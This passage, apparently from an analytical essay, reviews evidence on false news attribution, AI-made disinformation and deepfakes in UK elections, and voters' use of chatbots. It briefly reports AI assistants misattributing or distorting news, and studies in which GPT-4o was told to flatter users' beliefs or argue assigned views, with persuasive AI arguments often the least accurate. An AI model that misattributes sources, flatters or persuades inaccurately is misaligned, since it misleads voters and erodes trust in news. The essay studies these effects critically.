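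Among messages with the BBC label, true ones scored 0.125 higher than false ones, and the published intervals imply a range from about zero to 0.25. The true difference could therefore be larger than the 0.205 that the researchers treat as an important effect of the label. There is somewhat better evidence that false messages with the label scored similarly to true messages with no source. The false ones scored 0.047 higher, with a range from about −0.08 to 0.17. A BBC logo can seemingly make a false claim roughly as believable as a true claim shared without a source.

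The researchers also write that the label "disrupted" discernment, but their test of the hypothesis does not support a claim that strong. It is safer to conclude that the label made true and false messages more credible by similar amounts and did not help people tell them apart. People who treat a familiar logo as proof could therefore still be misled.

### How far the results go

The choice of messages may have made it unusually difficult to tell true from false. The false climate message claimed that the Sun's natural cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, while the accurate one put the drop at 0.1°C to 0.2°C. Few people were likely to know which number was right, and someone who knew only that the planet is warming might have rejected both. This may also explain why participants planned to treat true and false messages in much the same way, since people have no reason to challenge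 a falsehood they don't recognize. Vaccari and colleagues instead suggest that people may be unwilling to challenge falsehoods on messaging apps, as the interviews indicated.

The chats were imaginary, and participants reported only what they thought they would do. It is easier to say in a survey that you would question a relative's message than to do it. Participants could not click or copy the BBC link, so they could not make the simplest check, seeing whether the story existed. Every labelled message used the BBC brand, which is unusually popular and trusted in the UK. Without a version that carried a less trusted or invented outlet, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the BBC's reputation and how much from having a logo and a link at all.

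Vaccari and colleagues advise platforms to penalise people who falsely attribute news to reputable organisations. They accept that this is easier on public social media than in encrypted chats, where they recommend better digital literacy programmes and support for fact-checkers. They also warn that media-literacy campaigns that tell people to check the source may fail or backfire if people cannot recognise a false attribution. The experiment gives this warning some support, although it did not test any campaign. Better advice might be to look for the story on the news organisation's own website, since copying a logo is much easier for a forger than publishing on that site.

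### AI and borrowed news brands

AI can now fake a convincing presenter as well as a logo, though the 2023 experiment tested neither AI-made video nor AI assistants. In October 2026 a deepfake on social media showed BBC newsreader Sally Bundock apparently reporting that an Indian passenger had tried to hijack a Flydubai flight to Tel Aviv. According to Full Fact's *Video supposedly showing BBC News linking Indian passenger to Flydubai attack* (2026), the BBC confirmed that the video was fake, and Bundock wore the same outfit in a genuine broadcast from the day before the incident. The Indian national in the real story was a pilot whom the attacker had stabbed. AI assistants can also attribute false information to a broadcaster without anyone intending to deceive. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public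 broadcasters assessed 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and significant problems of some kind in 45%. In one case, Gemini presented a satirical Radio France segment as fact. Those versions are now well out of date, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants. But such errors could damage trust in news organisations, since 42% of UK adults in separate BBC research said they would trust an original news source less if an AI summary contained mistakes.

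## Chadwick's evidence from the 2024 UK general election

In June 2024, Chadwick supplied data analysis and commentary to the investigations team at ABC News, part of Australia's public broadcaster. The work addressed who spreads false messages during a real campaign, which experiments can't show, although they can show how people respond to such messages.

### Five Facebook pages run from Nigeria

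On 29 June, five days before the vote, ABC News's *Tories ‘highly alarmed’ by network of pro-Russian Facebook pages* (2024) reported that five coordinated Facebook pages were spreading Kremlin talking points. Some of the pages supported Reform UK, the right-wing populist party led by Nigel Farage. They had about 190,000 followers in total, according to Nation.Cymru's *Dowden* (2024). *Claims about Russian interference in General Election ‘cobblers’, says Farage* (Durrant, 2024) explains that ABC linked the pages by checking their administrators' locations (mostly Nigeria), tracking their paid advertisements and comparing their posts, which were similar and often published at the same time. One page had allegedly posted an AI-made picture of at least five full dinghies near chalk cliffs.

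After ABC published its report, Chadwick looked for the network on other platforms. He found that its racist, anti-immigrant accounts were also active on X and were targeting both the UK and French elections. He discussed this with the German public news organisation ARD-aktuell in an interview. His short account does not explain how he matched the accounts, so the finding is hard to check.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Anti-Ukraine Facebook network targeting UK voters on left and right* describes a parallel inquiry that found a sixth page. All six were created or repurposed within one week in August 2023. Four promoted far-right views to about 192,000 followers, and two promoted far-left ones to about 15,000. In June 2024, two of the pages posted the same viral image within a day of each other, one to mock Labour and the other to mock Reform. The pages also ran dozens of political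 ads without the label Facebook requires to show who paid. One advertisement called Farage "the people's champion" and disappeared from Facebook's public advertising library the next day.

The coordination and the unlabelled advertisements are therefore well established. Meta, which has internal data that reporters lack, also confirmed that people in Nigeria were running pages presented as British, and it removed the pages. The pages also clearly used AI-made images, although neither investigation seems to have measured how many posts contained them.

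The claim that Russia directed the pages is an inference. Outside experts recognised tactics from earlier Russian operations, such as arguing both sides of an issue at once. Facebook had also found in 2020 that people linked to the Internet Research Agency had recruited Nigerians and Ghanaians to target US voters. But one of the Bureau's own experts pointed out that anyone can copy a tactic. The better evidence is that all six pages attacked Ukraine, although they otherwise posted almost exclusively about British politics. Someone who only wanted clicks would have had little reason to attack Ukraine on both far-left and far-right pages.

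Still, this doesn't show who was paying. Foreign pages that stir up anger about migration can be purely commercial, like the Sri Lankan network described in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Hate for profit* (2026). Meta's statement about the Nigerian pages did not mention Russia. Jennings and Chadwick are appropriately careful in calling the campaign "foreign". But Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, that networks linked to the Russian government were responsible, citing only ABC's report for the claim.

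Farage dismissed the talk of Russian bots as "cobblers" and "the Russia hoax", and asked how much money the Conservatives had taken from Russian sources. His response fairly challenges the inference about Russia but doesn't address the evidence of coordination. Oliver Dowden, the Conservative deputy prime minister, called the findings "gravely concerning" in one statement and "relatively typical, low-level stuff" in a television interview.

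The case also does not meet Chadwick and Stanyer's definition of deception. Meta identified the country where the administrators worked but not who, if anyone, had hired them, and nobody surveyed the followers to find out whether they had come to believe anything false.

### Between panic and complacency

In their December 2024 article, Jennings and Chadwick reject two opposite reactions to AI in elections. Early in the year, commentators predicted that deepfake videos would throw democracies into crisis. When no such crisis was apparent in the UK, "nothing to see here" became the fashionable view, just as journalists were uncovering serious cases. Jennings and Chadwick think new technologies often have substantial effects that are subtle and slow to appear. They also worry that exaggerated fears make people fatalistic.

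They argue that AI-made text, still images and audio could matter more than video. Their audio examples include a fake recording of London mayor Sadiq Khan from the spring 2024 mayoral campaign and one of Labour's Wes Streeting from the general election. McLoughlin, in *The threat to democracy that wasn't?*, likewise found that the deepfake videos of party leaders in Facebook advertisements were mostly crude financial scams, while the fake audio was more convincing. In one fake clip, Streeting appeared to make disparaging comments about Gaza, an issue that had cost him support, and he held his seat by only 528 votes. The clip could conceivably have affected such a close result, but nobody has shown that it did.

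For text, they cite a Kremlin-backed network of fake news sites. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Russian disinformation networks ramp up attacks on European elections* (2024) covers five British sites in the network, which were inactive by then. One of them, the *London Crier*, falsely reported that Ukraine's President Zelensky had bought Highgrove, King Charles's private residence, for $20 million, and a Russian embassy reposted the story. The intelligence company Recorded Future found that the network had used AI to copy, translate and rewrite mainstream news with a political slant. One site in the network even left "Sure, here's a short title" at the start of a headline. AI clearly made the sites easy to fill, but the Bureau's reporters found it hard to tell how many people the sites reached.

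One of the same network's French sites falsely claimed that Zelensky's wife had bought a €4.5 million Bugatti, using a forged invoice and a deepfake video of a supposed dealership employee. Jennings and Chadwick wrote that deepfake videos were "largely absent" from these operations. That may still be right, but the example shows that a single false story can combine several formats.

Many of the AI-made images in the campaign did not look like photographs, but Jennings and Chadwick think they could still stir strong emotions. They attribute the artificial look to limits that AI companies had placed on their image generators under pressure from fact-checkers, citizens and regulators. X's Grok was an exception. Major technology companies had also signed an accord on AI in elections in February 2024. Jennings and Chadwick conclude that public pressure can change how companies design AI, and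 that quick, well-informed regulation is achievable. However, they offer no evidence that the limits caused the artificial look, which could also reflect the creators' taste or the generators' weaknesses.

They also want to use AI against misinformation, as the British fact-checking charity Full Fact already did in 2024. According to the charity's *A system under strain* (2026), its AI tools analysed more than 136 million words during the election campaign, and its staff published verdicts on about 217 claims. AI can evidently search much more material than people could read, while fact-checkers still decide what is true.

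### Why counting posts is not enough

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, also looked for AI-made disinformation in the campaign. Its researchers found only 16 confirmed viral cases, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024), and concluded that such content had not meaningfully affected the result. Stockwell, who worked on the research, says this was because there was little AI-made content compared with, for example, false statements by politicians and influencers, and because the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them.

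Jennings and Chadwick did not claim that AI had changed the result, so they can accept all of this. A count of viral cases is also a poor measure of the activity that concerns them most. A site may publish hundreds of AI-rewritten articles without any of them going viral, and the count omits fakes that nobody has confirmed.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue more generally that people have overestimated AI's effect on elections. Party loyalty, social identity and circumstances shape voters' views before a campaign starts, so persuading them is difficult even with a lot of money. Simon and Altay cite Kalla and Broockman's analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections, which found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. A cheap fake faces the same crowded media and party loyalties that professional campaigns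 struggle to overcome.

This is a good reason to doubt predictions that deepfakes will swing national elections, but it is less reassuring about Chadwick's main concern, because a voter can support the same party as before and still trust the news less. Simon and Altay do share the worry about fatalism, arguing that alarmist talk about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy.

Neither side can settle the matter with counts of posts, views or followers. Jennings and Chadwick mention that Global Witness, a campaign group, found automated accounts on X whose divisive posts had 150 million views. The UK has fewer than 70 million people, so many of those views must have been repeat views, or have come from abroad or from automated accounts. Follower numbers can be just as misleading. Meta said that most followers of the Nigerian-run pages were outside the UK, primarily in Vietnam, and that this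 was consistent with fake engagement meant to make the pages look popular. However, an analyst sampled 600 of the accounts that interacted most often with the pages and found that most listed UK locations.

Even with an accurate count of the British voters who saw a post, researchers would not know what those voters would have thought without it. Suppose 100,000 people see a false story about migrants and 60,000 of them vote for Reform. If 60,000 would have done so anyway, the story did not add to Reform's vote. To estimate an effect on votes or trust, researchers need a comparison group, ideally one chosen at random, and measurements from before and after. A fake that few people saw may still have done harm. ABC's investigation made the front page of the *Sunday Times*, so many people who never saw the Facebook pages learned that foreigners might be manipulating the election. Chadwick had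 suggested that such coverage can cause distrust.

In PoliticsHome's *Were Fears Of Disinformation During The Election Exaggerated?*, Martin Innes, whose team at Cardiff University was monitoring the campaign, describes the public on social media as having "quite low trust and high cynicism". He thinks this is bad for politics but may help protect people from disinformation. His example is a deepfake of the Labour candidate Luke Akehurst insulting local residents. Users added a note to the post pointing out that Akehurst was wearing a remembrance poppy, which did not fit the supposed date of the remarks.

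But noticing the poppy took care and an interest in the truth, which is closer to what Vaccari and Chadwick call scepticism than to the cynicism they worry about. Distrust can also be misplaced. Stockwell describes how internet users accused Mark Matlock, a real Reform candidate, of not existing because his profile picture seemed to have been edited with AI. He received online abuse.

### AI in UK elections since 2024

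Jennings and Chadwick wrote that convincing deepfake video was difficult to produce "for now at least". They were right to qualify the claim, since people in the recent experiment by Shykula and colleagues recognised only about half of the clips from newer video generators as fake. Three days before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake falsely showed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. It drew hundreds of thousands of views within days, according to Gulf Today, but she won. In a report on deepfakes attacking the UK government, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, identified 73 apparently coordinated TikTok accounts styled as news sites. One video about an invented curfew had 430,000 views on TikTok.

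Lepper's *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates* (2026) reports a poll for the think tank Demos in which 30% of respondents said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-made content about a candidate or politician before the May 2026 elections. Opinium surveyed 2,005 UK adults between 30 April and 6 May, according to its *AI, elections and online misinformation*. The figure includes any AI-made content, so it could cover obvious jokes as well as attempts to deceive. Respondents may also have missed good fakes or mistaken genuine videos for AI.

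Full Fact suspected AI involvement in four of its published fact checks in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025. The charity warns that it chooses which claims to check, so these numbers do not measure how common AI-made content is. It still finds genuine information used misleadingly more often than outright fabrication. In April 2026, for example, it found at least 14 local election leaflets with charts that were unsourced, misleading or without reliable evidence for their claims about how people would vote. In May, it checked a false claim that a newly elected Reform councillor did not exist, which was similar to the earlier rumour about Matlock.

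Full Fact also commissioned a YouGov poll at the end of March 2026. Only 3% of UK adults said it was very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated, and 80% were concerned about political misinformation. Of those concerned, 48% (about 38% of all adults) said misinformation had affected their trust in political institutions over the past year, and 27% (about 22% of all adults) said it had affected how likely they were to vote. The poll supports Chadwick's view that the harm may lie in lost trust, but it relies on people's own explanations of their feelings. The questions also covered all political misinformation, so the answers can't show how much AI contributed.

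The safeguards that Jennings and Chadwick welcomed have had a mixed record since. Meta has replaced its US fact-checking programme with notes written by users, TikTok has reportedly cut hundreds of trust and safety staff, and Google has ended its funding for Full Fact. In January 2026, Facebook made it harder to find where a page's managers are located, so the first step of ABC's investigation is now harder to repeat. But the Electoral Commission piloted a deepfake detection tool for the May elections, and Jennion, in *Disinformation Goes Local*, reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has announced a National Centre for Information Defence to tackle disinformation. Full Fact is still asking for rules on political deepfakes in electoral law.

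### Voters who ask chatbots

Jennings and Chadwick mention chatbots that help canvassers and candidates, but not voters who use them to learn about politics. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, investigated this use with researchers from the Collective Intelligence Project and the AI company Anthropic. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the 2024 election. About 41% of them used chatbots, and 32% of those users had asked one about politics or current affairs, or 13% of all eligible voters. The abstract describes this as seeking information relevant to their vote in the week before the election. But the questionnaire asked about the previous four weeks and any UK political issue or current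 affairs, so fewer people may have used a chatbot to help them decide how to vote. When a separate question listed possible sources of political information, only 9% selected chatbots.

The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 other UK residents. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. They then researched two of these topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an ordinary internet search, and rated the statements again. The other topics served as a comparison.

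Doing research improved people's discernment by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots inform people as well as search does, but it is safer to say that both helped and that the trial found no clear difference between them. They had decided in advance that any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 would be negligible, and the interval extends well beyond that range on both sides, so chatbots could be somewhat worse than search or somewhat better.

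Whether people used a chatbot or a search engine also made no clear difference to how their trust in institutions, experts, media and technology changed. In separate trials with 1,711 people, researchers instructed GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen view or to support what the user already believed. Neither version clearly changed people's beliefs in true and false statements more than the ordinary version. That result may not apply to other chatbots or instructions. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), later experiments found that conversations with AI can change political opinions, and that the most persuasive arguments tend to be the least accurate. The models in the 2024 trials are now long out of date. Newer chatbots can usually search the web, and search engines now include AI summaries, so the effects of chatbots and search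 engines would be harder to separate today.

More voters seem to use chatbots now. *How AI is shaping elections*, a 2026 survey of 2,137 UK adults by Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, found that 20.3% used chatbots for political information, compared with 9% in the 2024 survey. Some of this increase may come from the sample, since 93.1% of respondents had used a chatbot, while Full Fact puts the share of UK adults who use AI tools at 54%. Only 4.5% said AI had helped them decide how to vote, though 14.1% were open to it. Among those who had asked AI about a politician, 10.1% said the answer made them less favourable and 9.6% more favourable. These reported changes almost cancel out overall, but they may not for a particular politician, and people may misjudge what changed their minds.
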